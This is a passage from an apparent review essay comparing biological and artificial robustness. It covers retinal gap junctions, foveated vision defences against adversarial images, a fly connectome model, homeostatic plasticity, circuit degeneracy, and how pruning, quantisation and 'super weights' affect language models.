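Gap junctions are the best candidate for a signal that physically smooths away a perturbation. They connect neighbouring light-sensitive cells in the retina, so current flows from a cell with a higher voltage to one with a lower voltage and evens out their differences. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, modelled this with one cell for each pixel:

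C dVᵢ/dt = −g_L(Vᵢ − E_L) + g_gap Σⱼ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ

C is the cell's capacitance, g_L and E_L describe how current leaks through its membrane, and g_gap is the conductance of each junction with a neighbour j. The current Iᵢ depends on the pixel's brightness. The model runs for 300 milliseconds, and each cell's peak voltage over that time becomes the input to an ordinary image-recognition network.

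Yue and colleagues used a leak of 1.4 nanosiemens and examined junctions of up to 5 nanosiemens. By the equation, with junctions of 5 and once the voltages settle, a checkerboard that alternates from pixel to pixel has only 1.4 / (1.4 + 8 × 5), or about 3%, of the effect of an equally large change in overall brightness. Stripes that repeat every 16 pixels have about 65% of that effect. The retina model is therefore mostly a blur, and it should stop fine-grained perturbations much better than coarse ones.

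The team tested it on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The single-step attack changed each pixel by up to about 4/255, and PGD by up to about 8/255 over 30 steps. Some networks also trained on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that each network classified correctly.

| Network behind the retina model | Single step | PGD | Single step, trained with noise | PGD, trained with noise |
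|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.9 | 47.5 | 75.7 | 83.1 |
| VGG19 | 70.9 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Inception V3 | 56.0 | 43.6 | 79.4 | 85.0 |

Compressing the images or using fewer brightness levels left accuracy at only about 10% under PGD attack. The best retina results came close to the roughly 89% an ordinary network scores on clean images.

However, the attacks were not adaptive. The researchers computed each perturbation from the recognition network alone and applied the retina model's filter afterwards. The table also shows that two of the noise-trained networks did better against PGD than against the single-step attack, although PGD searched for longer and could change the pixels twice as much. When a stronger attack does less damage, the usual reason is that its gradients are bad.

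Yue's team then checked this advantage by rewriting the retina model as a recurrent artificial network with 600 time steps, which let gradients pass through it. Attacks that used these gradients succeeded, and the advantage disappeared. They concluded that gap junctions probably "mask the true gradient".

They suggest that this may still protect real eyes, because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. But an attacker doesn't need that feedback to calculate a gradient if they have a good model of the eye, as Guo's team had of monkey neurons. Gap junctions may well help with ordinary visual noise, and a filter that weakens fine-grained changes could be one reason perturbations from standard networks hardly affect people. But the experiment gives no evidence that gap junctions protect against an attacker who takes them into account.

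The rewritten model also illustrates the simulation argument on a small scale. A computer can reproduce the circuit, including its supposed protection, but has to update 1,024 voltages 600 times for a single 32-by-32 image. The retina gets the same result from currents that flow by themselves. Nearly all the voltages peaked between steps 120 and 240, so stopping the simulation at step 240 would give almost the same output with 40% of the updates.

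### Dendrites and neuromodulators

A real dendrite does some computing before its signal reaches the cell body. In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, Chavlis and Poirazi (2025) copied part of this structure. Each artificial dendrite receives only some of the inputs, applies its own simple function and passes the result to a single cell body. These networks matched or beat ordinary ones on several image-classification tasks with far fewer adjustable weights, and they were less prone to overfitting (learning accidental details of the training images).

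That is evidence that the brain's wiring can help a machine learn. The dendrites are software, so the method needs no living tissue. But resisting overfitting is different from resisting an attack, because tests for overfitting use new images that nobody has chosen to cause errors.

Nayebi and Ganguli's earlier proposal, which pushed units into a saturated range, was designed specifically to resist attacks. It has the same problem as spikes. A saturated unit has a slope close to zero, so a gradient attack gets almost no guidance even if a damaging perturbation exists. Only an attack that gets around the flat slopes could show whether one does.

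Neuromodulators could affect robustness by changing a cell's gain, the amount by which it amplifies its input. But a neuromodulator that doubles every cell's response doubles the effect of a perturbation as well as that of the image. To protect the network, it would have to act more selectively, for example by raising the threshold to remove weak signals or by boosting only the cells that matter for the task. An artificial network can do either by shifting or multiplying its units' outputs, so the chemistry would not be essential.

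### Analog chips

Engineers can also test the medium by building it. Many analog chips store each weight as the conductance of a tiny memory device. An input voltage Vᵢ drives a current GᵢⱼVᵢ through the device, and the currents from many devices add up on a shared wire:

Iⱼ = Σᵢ GᵢⱼVᵢ

The chip does the multiplications and the sum in one physical step, without fetching the weights from a separate memory. This can save a lot of energy.

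It usually makes accuracy harder to maintain. No two devices are identical, each reading includes noise, and some materials slowly change. In phase-change memory, which stores a value in the structure of a glass-like material, conductance falls roughly as

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

Suppose ν is 0.05 and the first reading comes after one minute. A day later, the conductance has fallen by about 30%. If every device lost the same share, the chip could scale its outputs back up. But if ν is 0.04 in one device and 0.06 in another, two weights that started out equal differ by about 16% after a day, and no single scaling factor can correct both.

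Engineers therefore add similar errors to the weights during training, so that the network does not depend on exact values, and they recalibrate the chip as it ages. Mead's retina chips also needed feedback to cancel the mismatch between transistors. In these cases, the robustness comes from learning and correction, which are needed largely because the parts are analog.

In simulations, Zha's team added noise to the voltages of their spiking cells. With mild noise, the network classified 88.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With noise five times as strong, accuracy fell to 64.5%, even with their defence. They did not test a physical chip, where errors would also differ from device to device and change over time.

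Hardware errors might hinder an attacker who works from a perfect digital copy of the weights, but only because the attacker doesn't know what the errors are. An attacker who can measure the chip's outputs can refine the attack on the chip itself.

In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton used the variation between devices to argue for a different kind of computer. Ordinary computers keep software separate from hardware, so the same weights work on any machine. This requires every machine to follow its instructions exactly, which takes energy. Hinton proposed letting each machine learn to use its own analog parts, however they vary. The parts could then be cheap and imprecise, but the learned weights would be useless in any other machine and would be lost when the hardware failed. He called this "mortal computation".

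Backpropagation works poorly on such a machine because it requires an accurate description of what the hardware does. Hinton's alternative uses two forward passes, one with real data and one with false data, and each layer adjusts its own weights so that it responds strongly to the real data and weakly to the false. Transferring what an old machine has learned would require training a new one to match its responses to examples.

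A machine of this kind would tolerate flaws in its own parts because it would have learned with them. But it would have no exact backups, which let a digital network survive the destruction of any one computer. Its quirks might make it slightly harder to attack with perturbations computed on another machine, but this would be a weak defence, since perturbations often transfer between networks that differ much more than two such machines would.

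## Do eye movements, feedback and brain-like wiring make vision harder to fool?

An image-recognition network usually receives a photograph as a grid of equally sharp pixels. The eye samples a scene much less evenly, because its light-sensitive cells are concentrated in the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, and thin out towards the edges. Shah and Raj (2023) note in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* that people see less than 1% of their visual field in full detail. People compensate by moving their eyes, usually several times a second. Later visual areas in the brain also send signals back to earlier ones, whereas most image-recognition networks only send signals forward.

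Blurry peripheral vision, eye movements and feedback between brain areas could all make vision harder to fool. Low resolution away from the center of gaze removes fine-grained perturbations along with other fine detail, and a brain that grows up with mostly blurred input may learn to rely on larger shapes. Each time the eyes settle on a new point, they sample the scene differently, so a perturbation that works at one point may fail at the next. Feedback might let later visual areas, which combine information from a wide region, correct mistakes made in earlier ones.

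Fixations help less against an attacker who knows about them. Suppose a network averages its scores over five fixations. A perturbation computed for only one fixation might lower that fixation's score by 1.0 and the other four by 0.1 each, so the average falls by 0.28. If the attacker instead targets all five at once and lowers every score by 0.5, the average falls by 0.5. A fair test has to attack all the fixations together.

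### Networks with a retina

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues, 2020) tested two forms of uneven sampling. One network sampled photographs densely around a chosen point and sparsely further away, as the retina does. The other imitated the primary visual cortex, where cells respond to patches of several sizes. It took four square crops around the point, from 40 to 240 pixels wide, shrank the larger ones to 40 by 40 pixels and processed each crop in a separate branch. Both networks averaged their outputs over five fixed points.

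These networks were up to about 30 percentage points more accurate than the best ordinary network for perturbations of up to 0.02 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about five brightness steps out of 255. In some tests they were no more accurate, and the advantage disappeared for larger perturbations. Adversarial training protected a network better on CIFAR-10. On clean ImageNet photographs, the retinal version got 62.9% right and the cortical version 56.3%, compared with 59.5% for a standard network.

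The researchers also tested simpler explanations. Looking at five ordinary crops did not protect a network as well as retinal sampling did, and shrinking and enlarging the image evenly made a network less robust. So the uneven sampling seems to matter, perhaps because it leads the network to use larger features. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, since multi-step attacks did more damage than single-step ones, and attacks that used the network's gradients did more damage than attacks that didn't.

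Shah and Raj kept all the pixels but made the image blurrier and less colourful farther from the fixation point. During testing, a program that predicts where people look chose five fixation points. Under attack, their networks were up to 33 percentage points more accurate than networks with Vuyyuru's retinal sampling, and up to 15 points more accurate than networks with the V1 front end discussed earlier. Adversarial training still protected better against attacks, though it did worse on strong common corruptions. Both the blur and the loss of colour contributed to the gain, but the method also adds random noise to every image, which can protect a network by itself.

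*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-attention network that combines information at several scales and decides at each stage which patches of the image to process. Using about half the patches, it classified 81.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary network of the same type, and did about 35% less arithmetic. The paper also reports an average improvement of 27% across 12 attacks. But the decision to process a patch is all or nothing, like a spike, so the robustness claim should be tested with an attack that uses a surrogate gradient for that step.

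### A dispute over many resolutions

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) made the most ambitious claim for a defence based on eye movements. Even when people stare at one point, their eyes make tiny jumps called microsaccades, which shift the image on the retina. Larger movements change how sharply the eye sees an object. The researchers imitated both effects by giving a network several copies of an image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, each with random noise and small random changes in position, contrast and colour.

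The network also made predictions at several layers, because an attack that fools the last layer often affects earlier ones less. A voting rule combined these predictions so that a large error in one layer could not determine the answer. This method has no particular connection to eye movements.

Under AutoAttack at the standard epsilon of 8/255, the network reportedly classified about 72% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without adversarial training, and about 48% of images in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. Those scores rivalled those of the best adversarially trained networks. When the researchers changed images to fool the network, the changes often looked like the target object to people. The researchers took this as another sign of robustness.

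The first version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, by Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), reported that an adaptive attack left the defense with almost no robustness. But *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, by Fort (January 2025), showed that the attack had exceeded the limit on how much it could change an image. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its changes from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255, twenty times the limit.

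Zhang's team acknowledged the bug and repeated the test within the limit, adding results from a second group. The defence had 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, but only 11% and 14% under the corrected adaptive attacks. The random changes and the voting rule had masked the gradients. The test used only 100 images from each collection, but a sampling error of a few points would still leave the original claim wrong. The result also shows that a network can have perturbations that look meaningful to people and still be easy to fool.

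Fort reported preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that used all 54 layers of its network. Zhang and colleagues did not test that version, or one that combined the defence with adversarial training, because nobody had released the code for either. It's unclear how much of the remaining robustness comes from the multiple resolutions rather than the added noise.

Fort also argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the network. He showed a lecture audience two altered images, a house that the network had labelled a road and a sea that it had labelled a mountain, and the audience mostly chose the same labels. If such cases are common, the standard test underestimates robustness. But the audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of labels, so the objection that Dujmović's team raised to forced choices applies here too.

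### A network with a fly's wiring

These networks borrow general ideas from biology. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a model based on a connectome, a map of which nerve cells connect to which. The model, FlyNet, represents part of a fruit fly's visual system with 45,669 neurons and 1.51 million connections.

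The map fixes which neurons connect and how many synapses join them. Training adjusts only 734 other values, such as how quickly each type of cell responds. Earlier researchers had trained the model to estimate motion in an animated film, and its cells came to respond much like real fly neurons, although the training used no recordings from flies.

Garcia-Duran and colleagues showed the model a sphere or cube approaching on a course to hit or just miss the viewer. A small artificial network, trained separately, used the activity of 5,768 motion-sensitive T4 and T5 cells to classify each approach as a hit or a miss. The attacks altered the pattern on the object's surface rather than the pixels of each frame, so the perturbation moved and grew with the object.

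The researchers compared FlyNet with several other networks, including two controls whose cells respond over time in the same way as FlyNet's. The dense control connects the same types of cell but does not reproduce the wiring of individual cells, the synapse counts or whether each synapse excites or inhibits. It has 7.51 million connections. The sparse control is a copy of the dense one, pruned to 1.51 million connections and retrained.

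The table also includes a convolutional network, which receives two frames at a time, and RAFT, a much larger network designed to estimate motion. Accuracy is averaged over a range of perturbation strengths.

| Network | Arithmetic operations (billions) | Accuracy under texture attack, L2 | Accuracy under texture attack, L-infinity | Accuracy with random noise on the texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
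| FlyNet | 0.186 | 37.9% | 56.9% | 98.9% |
| Dense control | 0.783 | 53.7% | 65.8% | 99.1% |
| Sparse control | 0.183 | 61.6% | 67.5% | 98.5% |
| Convolutional, two frames | 78.8 | 38.5% | 59.2% | 93.1% |
| RAFT, 12 refinements | 27,402 | 76.6% | 79.3% | 98.6% |

FlyNet coped well with all six common video corruptions, including flicker, fog and camera shake, averaging at least about 87% accuracy on each. It used roughly 147,000 times less arithmetic than RAFT. However, optimised textures easily fooled it. Both controls were more robust than FlyNet on almost every test, including every adversarial attack, although the sparse control did worse under flicker.

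The fly's detailed wiring therefore seems to save computation rather than protect against attack. The saving may come from having few connections rather than from their exact arrangement, since the sparse control needs just as little arithmetic. The comparison doesn't isolate the wiring completely, because training could adjust about 1.5 million values in the sparse control but only 734 in FlyNet. The researchers also tested only one trained copy of each network, so some differences could be due to chance in training.

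### Memory and repeated processing

FlyNet probably resists common corruptions because its cells' activity changes gradually, which smooths out disturbances that vary from frame to frame. A convolutional network can get a similar benefit from more frames. With ten frames instead of two, its average accuracy on noisy textures rose from 93.1% to 99.3%, and it improved on the other common corruptions too.

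The study is also relevant to feedback, because RAFT repeatedly refines its estimate of the motion between two frames. Under the L2 attack, accuracy rose from 62.5% with one refinement to 76.6% with twelve. But extra refinements made no difference to accuracy under attacks that estimated gradients from the network's answers, or against textures computed on another network. This suggests that the refinements may help partly by making the gradients harder to follow instead of removing the weakness. In versions of RAFT trained on the fly's coarse input, extra refinements had little or no consistent effect.

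RAFT's refinements are only a rough substitute for feedback between visual areas. The evidence from people is also indirect, and the viewing times in Gaziv's experiment gave little sign that feedback makes people harder to fool.

### One weakness behind a texture and an illusion

The fly study also examined why the textures work. In an illusion called reverse-phi, a pattern's bright and dark areas swap between frames as it moves. People, monkeys and flies then see it moving in the opposite direction, and flies turn their bodies accordingly. When Garcia-Duran and colleagues inverted the contrast of an approaching object, FlyNet's estimated probability of a collision dropped sharply at each inversion and then recovered.

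They suspected that reverse-phi and the adversarial textures disrupt the same calculation. A simple motion detector compares the brightness at one point with the brightness at a neighbouring point a moment later. For an approaching object, whose image expands outward, the relevant quantity is

g(τ) = average of [C_in(t − τ) × C_out(t) − C_out(t − τ) × C_in(t)]

C is a point's brightness minus the mean brightness of the whole view, and τ is the delay. "In" and "out" are neighbouring points, with "in" closer to the centre. The average covers all such pairs and all moments. A positive g indicates expansion and a negative g contraction.

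A bright spot starts at the inner of two points, so C_in is 1 and C_out is 0. After the delay it has moved to the outer point, so C_in is 0 and C_out is 1. This gives g = 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1, which signals expansion. If the spot turns dark as it moves outward, the later C_out is −1 and g = 1 × (−1) − 0 × 0 = −1. A bright spot moving inward also gives −1, so the detector cannot distinguish the two.

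An unchanging texture can have the same effect because its parts move as the object approaches. If its light and dark patches are spaced the right way, a bright patch is at the inner point and, after the delay, a dark patch is at the outer one. Suppose regular stripes move outward at a steady speed and the two points are less than half a cycle apart. Then g is negative when the stripes move more than half a cycle but less than a full cycle during the delay. Wagon wheels in films can seem to turn backwards for much the same reason.

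The researchers tested whether the textures fooled FlyNet only because they were unfamiliar. They started from a texture that fooled the model and searched for the nearest one that restored the correct answer. This new texture was just as far from anything in the training set, yet FlyNet again recognised the collision and estimated the object's position and velocity more accurately. The value of g closely followed the errors in these estimates.

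The strongest evidence comes from textures that the researchers designed without using the network. Adjusting a texture only to lower g at a delay of 80 milliseconds was enough to fool the model, and the estimated probability of a collision fell to about 0.3. When they raised g instead, the probability stayed above 0.8.

A direct comparison of cell activity is less convincing. Responses to reverse-phi had a correlation of 0.874 with responses to the adversarial textures, but also 0.864 with responses to the restored textures, which the model classified correctly.

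### From a model fly to a real one

Nobody has yet shown these textures to flies. FlyNet replaces the cells that detect approaching objects and trigger the fly's escape jump with an artificial network. It also lacks spikes, random synapses, neuromodulators and synaptic plasticity. Any of these differences could make a real fly respond differently from the model. The researchers also had to combine parts of two trained models because neither reproduced the known preferences of all the motion-sensitive cells.

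The size of the texture attacks also can't be compared with the pixel limits in the image experiments. These attacks change a whole surface, often visibly, so FlyNet's failure does not show that a fly is vulnerable to changes as small as those that fool image-recognition networks.

Still, reverse-phi does mislead real flies, and their T4 and T5 cells respond to the same correlation between neighbouring points, so it is plausible that flies share the model's weakness. An experimenter could test this by showing flies an approaching object with a texture that lowers g and recording whether they fail to escape. Textures designed from g alone would be the best to try first, because they don't depend on the details of FlyNet or of the artificial network that reads its cells.

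## How do living circuits keep working as their parts change or die?

Images and textures disturb a visual system from outside, but a brain also changes from within. Its cells replace most of their proteins within days or weeks, synapses appear and disappear, and most nerve cells that die have no successor. Yet people still ride bicycles decades after learning how. A digital network in normal use doesn't face this problem, because its weights are numbers that stay the same until somebody changes them. (Analog chips do, since their stored weights drift.)

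### Holding activity steady

Learning itself can upset a circuit. Synapses between cells that fire together tend to strengthen, which makes the cells fire together even more. Homeostatic plasticity works against this runaway growth through slow adjustments that hold each cell's average activity near a set level. In its best-known form, synaptic scaling, a cell multiplies the strength of all its excitatory synapses by the same factor. A simple version of the rule is

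wᵢ ← wᵢ × [1 + η(1 − r/r*)]

where wᵢ is the strength of synapse i, r is the cell's recent average activity, r* is its target and η sets the speed. The weights grow when activity is below target and shrink when it is above.

Suppose a cell has synapses with weights 1, 2 and 4. Each receives an input of 1, so the cell's activity is 7, which is also its target. If every input halves, activity falls to 3.5. With η = 0.5, the first adjustment multiplies all the weights by 1.25 and the second by about 1.19. The corrections get smaller as activity approaches 7, and the weights settle at 2, 4 and 8. Their ratios stay the same, so the cell keeps what it has learned about which inputs matter more. Adding 2.33 to every original weight would also restore the activity, but the strongest synapse would then be only 1.9 times as strong as the weakest, instead of four times.

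*Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity* reviews the experiments in which Turrigiano and colleagues discovered synaptic scaling in nerve cells grown in a dish. When they blocked all spikes with the poison tetrodotoxin, the synapses grew stronger over hours and days. When they blocked inhibition instead, the cells fired more at first, but over 48 hours the synapses weakened and firing returned almost to normal. According to *GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity*, researchers originally thought that a cell senses a drop in its own firing because less calcium enters, and responds by adding receptors at all its excitatory synapses.

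*Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* describes how Hengen and colleagues looked for the same regulation in living rats. They recorded from the visual cortex of young animals before and after closing one eye. Firing rates fell during the first two days, then returned to their earlier level over the next two or three, although the eye stayed closed. Individual cells returned to their own earlier rates, so the average did not recover merely because changes in different cells cancelled out.

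Adult brains regulate themselves less completely. Barnes, Sammons and colleagues (2015), in *Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo*, tracked individual cells in adult mice after the loss of an eye. Only some of the excitatory cells recovered their activity, and the inhibitory cells did not recover at all. The preserved ratios between synapse strengths may also be partly an effect of growing neurons in a dish. In *Homeostatic Plasticity Studied Using In Vivo Hippocampal Activity-Blockade*, researchers blocked activity in the hippocampus of living animals and found that synapses strengthened in three of the four cases they examined, but never all by the same factor.

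A circuit can also recover its activity without recovering its function. The rats' cells regained their firing rates, but the closed eye still saw nothing. Doubling a cell's weights amplifies the noise in its input as much as the signal. Homeostatic plasticity keeps cells in a range where they can respond and learn, which helps a circuit keep performing its task but does not guarantee it.

### When regulation goes wrong

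The same feedback can make a damaged circuit unstable. Consider a group of cells that excite one another with total strength w and also receive an outside input I. Their activity settles at

r = I / (1 − w)

With w = 0.6 and I = 2, r is 5. If an injury cuts the outside input to 0.2, scaling has to multiply all the connections by about 1.56 to bring r back to 5, which raises w to about 0.94. At w = 1, activity would sustain itself and keep growing until something stopped it. The cells' mutual connections would have had to strengthen by two thirds to reach that point before the injury, but after scaling they need to strengthen by only 7%. If the lost input came back before the cells scaled down, activity would jump to 50, ten times the target.

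Researchers have proposed this as one way a head injury can lead to epilepsy, in which large groups of cells fire together uncontrollably. This account is simplified, since real circuits include inhibition and epilepsy has many other causes, such as faulty ion channels. *Homeostatic synaptic scaling* notes that several neurological disorders disturb the balance between excitation and inhibition that scaling normally preserves, but that association alone does not show whether failed regulation causes the disorder or results from it.

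### Many settings for one rhythm

Many circuits can work with a wide range of combinations of settings, which makes them easier to keep working than if only one combination would do. This is an example of degeneracy, the ability of structurally different components or settings to produce the same function. *Variability of Neuronal Responses* distinguishes it from redundancy, in which identical parts do the same job.

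The standard example is a small circuit that drives rhythmic movements in the stomach of crabs and their relatives. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* lists its cells, which fire in a fixed order: one pacemaker, two others electrically coupled to it, one cell called LP and five to eight called PY. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit with different synapse strengths and cell properties. Widely different settings produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms.

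A model can show that such variety is possible, but not that animals have it. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of simulations was a suitable way to answer that question. Measurements do support it, though. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* reports that conductances, which measure how easily current flows through channels and synapses, can vary several-fold between circuits with nearly identical activity, in both mammals and invertebrates.

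Circuits that behave alike in normal conditions may fail differently. Suppose a circuit's output is the difference between two currents. The currents are 5 and 3 in one animal and 9 and 7 in another, so both outputs are 2. If heat multiplies the first current by 1.5 and the second by 1.2, the outputs become 3.9 and 5.1. Similarly, extreme temperatures make the crab circuit's rhythm break down differently in each animal. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that a circuit has many more adjustable properties than its output has features, so a disturbance can reveal differences that don't show during normal activity.

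The circuit also tolerates some changes better than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that, in a model, altering the channels within cells upset the rhythm more than altering the connections between them.

Degeneracy makes homeostatic regulation easier, because a circuit that has drifted from its old settings can settle on new ones. But a cell that monitors only its own average activity cannot directly detect whether it fires in the right order. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* studies this problem in simulated circuits. The circuits in its more uniform set all had the same firing order, yet seven of their 15 parameters varied over more than 94% of the allowed range.

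The crab's circuit mainly tolerates differences in the settings of its parts, but it still needs some of those parts. Each crab has only one LP cell, and no identical cell can take over if it dies.

Artificial networks have degeneracy too. Two networks of the same design that start from different random weights usually reach similar accuracy with quite different final weights. But a company that deploys a network normally runs exact copies of it, which share every weakness. The copies therefore lack the variety found among crabs, whose rhythms fail in different ways from one animal to another.

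### When the active cells change

In some parts of the brain, the set of cells that responds to a particular place or smell changes over days or weeks, although the animal behaves as before. This representational drift occurs, for example, in the hippocampus, which helps animals find their way. By contrast, *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* describes stable responses to sensory features in the mature visual and touch areas of the cortex. These areas may resist the changes that normal experience causes, or something may suppress those changes.

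Behaviour can survive drift if the changes in individual cells cancel out downstream. Suppose a later brain area adds the responses of two cells. One day, a familiar corner of a maze produces 3 spikes in the first cell and 1 in the second. A month later it produces 1 and 3, so the sum is still 4 even though each cell has changed a lot. With 1,000 cells and one weighted sum, the responses can change in 999 independent directions without affecting the result. Random drift falls mostly in those directions, for the same reason that random noise disrupts an artificial network less than an adversarial attack of the same size.

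A small part of the drift still affects the sum, and the effect accumulates. If the sum typically shifts by 0.1 standard deviations a day in a random direction, it will have shifted by about √100 × 0.1 = 1 standard deviation after 100 days. Over long periods, something therefore has to correct the later area as well, perhaps continued learning as the animal revisits the same places. How brains do this is unsettled.

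### What damaged brains recover

Drift is gradual, but a stroke cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain and can kill the tissue within hours. Over the following weeks and months, many patients regain some of the abilities they lost, as swelling goes down, surviving circuits reorganise and patients practise. Many are still left with a lasting disability. The location of the damage matters as well as its size. A small stroke in the brainstem can kill a person or leave them almost completely paralysed, while a larger one elsewhere may cause only mild problems.

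Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one whole hemisphere of the brain to stop seizures in children with severe epilepsy. Many of these children can later walk and hold a conversation, although they usually lose half their field of view and fine control of the hand on the side opposite the surgery. Adults who lose the main language areas generally recover much less language. Disease has often disrupted the child's affected hemisphere for years before the operation, so the other hemisphere may already have taken over some of its functions.

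In Parkinson's disease, cells that produce the transmitter dopamine die over many years. By the time movement problems appear, estimates of the loss in the most affected area range from about a third to well over half of these cells. The surviving cells can release more dopamine, and the cells that receive it can become more sensitive to it.

Such compensation can hide damage until too few cells remain. Suppose each surviving cell can increase its effect up to 2.5 times. The circuit then works normally until 60% of the cells are gone, because 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. With 70% gone, its maximum output is 75% of normal, and with 80% gone, it is 50%. A doctor who observed only the patient's movements would see nothing wrong until more than 60% of the cells were lost. The real course of the disease is less abrupt, but normal behaviour is still poor evidence that a circuit is intact.

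### What damaged language models lose

Engineers damage language models on purpose, mostly to make them smaller. They often measure the harm by the rise in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model seems to be choosing among.

Many models tolerate pruning, which permanently removes some of their weights. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) compared three pruning methods. Two left perplexity close to the original in most models, although one of them raised Falcon-7B's perplexity from 19.9 to 85.7. The third, which removes the smallest weights, generally did the most harm.

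Whole layers can be removed as well. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) cut layers from language models and then trained what was left to convert texts into lists of numbers, which are useful for search. Removing 30% to 50% of a model reduced performance only a little.

Rounding changes every weight a little. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) reports a perplexity of 11.0 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with weights stored in 16 bits. One rounding method raised it to 12.0 at about 4 bits per weight, 15.2 at about 3 bits and 358 at about 2 bits. Another method kept it to 22.6 at about 2 bits, so the harm depends on the rounding method as well as the amount of rounding.

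The effect of a bit error in memory depends heavily on which bit flips. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to about 0.5005. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent, the part that sets the scale, changes it to 32,768. A synapse's strength could not jump 65,536-fold, because its transmitter and receptors are limited. Rounding also avoids such jumps, so a model that still works after rounding may fail when a single bit flips.

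Removing a single weight can also ruin a language model's output. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a weight in Llama-7B whose removal made the model produce gibberish. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in models that divide each layer into many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word or part of a word. The table gives average scores on sets of test questions, and the sets differ between models. As controls, the researchers removed 7,000 other large weights from Llama-7B and randomly chosen experts from the other models.

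| Model | Part removed | Score before | Score after | Score with control removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 weight | 70.1 | 35.1 | 69.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 experts | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 experts | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 experts | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 experts | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

The critical weight in Llama-7B is in an early layer. It helps produce an enormous activation, which connections between layers carry through the rest of the model. Without the weight, the model gives more probability to common words such as "the" and less to meaningful ones. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. With the weight removed, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. When Yu's team restored the large activation but left the weight at zero,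 the model regained about two fifths of the lost accuracy, so the weight must matter in other ways too.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by removing one to six weights from each. Removing the two largest weights from comparable layers of five other models had almost no effect, which they present as evidence that the weakness is not universal. But they chose these weights by size alone, whereas Yu's team had located critical weights by the unusual activations they produce, and had already found that larger weights can be dispensable. The second group of models may well have critical weights that Subramanian's team did not remove.

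Spreading work over many experts may make single weights less critical. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) used Yu's method on four mixture-of-experts models, and only Qwen3 stopped producing coherent text. Wesel suggests that the other three were trained to share work more evenly at every step, though he did not test this. Su's results show that a model can still depend on a few whole experts.

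How bad the damage looks also depends on the measure. After the language model OLMo-7B lost two weights, its perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, yet it still answered 60.5% of a set of four-choice science questions correctly, down from 73.3%. When DeepSeek-R1 lost ten experts, its perplexity rose only from 3.3 to 5.2, but its scores on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 79% and 66% to zero.

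Milder damage can be hard to see for the same reason. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) tested models that round their activations. Two versions of a small Qwen3 model had almost the same perplexity, but their accuracy on trivia questions differed by 11 percentage points. Rounding mostly removed rarely seen facts and the ability to find information in the model's input, both of which contribute little to perplexity.

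### Comparing unlike kinds of damage

A child can learn to talk with one hemisphere, while a language model can collapse after losing one weight. These cases don't show that brains are more robust, because the two kinds of damage are not matched.

The biggest mismatch is how the damage is chosen. Yu's team searched for the most harmful weight, whereas a stroke or a cell's death doesn't seek out the brain's weakest point. If Llama-7B lost a random 1% of its weights, the critical one would survive 99% of the time. Most pruning methods deliberately remove the weights that seem to matter least, which makes networks look more tolerant of damage than random losses would. The small brainstem stroke shows that brains have critical regions too.

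Brains also get time to adjust after damage, whereas researchers usually test a damaged model immediately, without retraining it. The text encoders that lost up to half their layers are a closer comparison because their training continued after the damage. Losing a hemisphere also removes far more than losing a weight, so comparing the robustness of the two systems requires measuring performance across a range of injury sizes in both.

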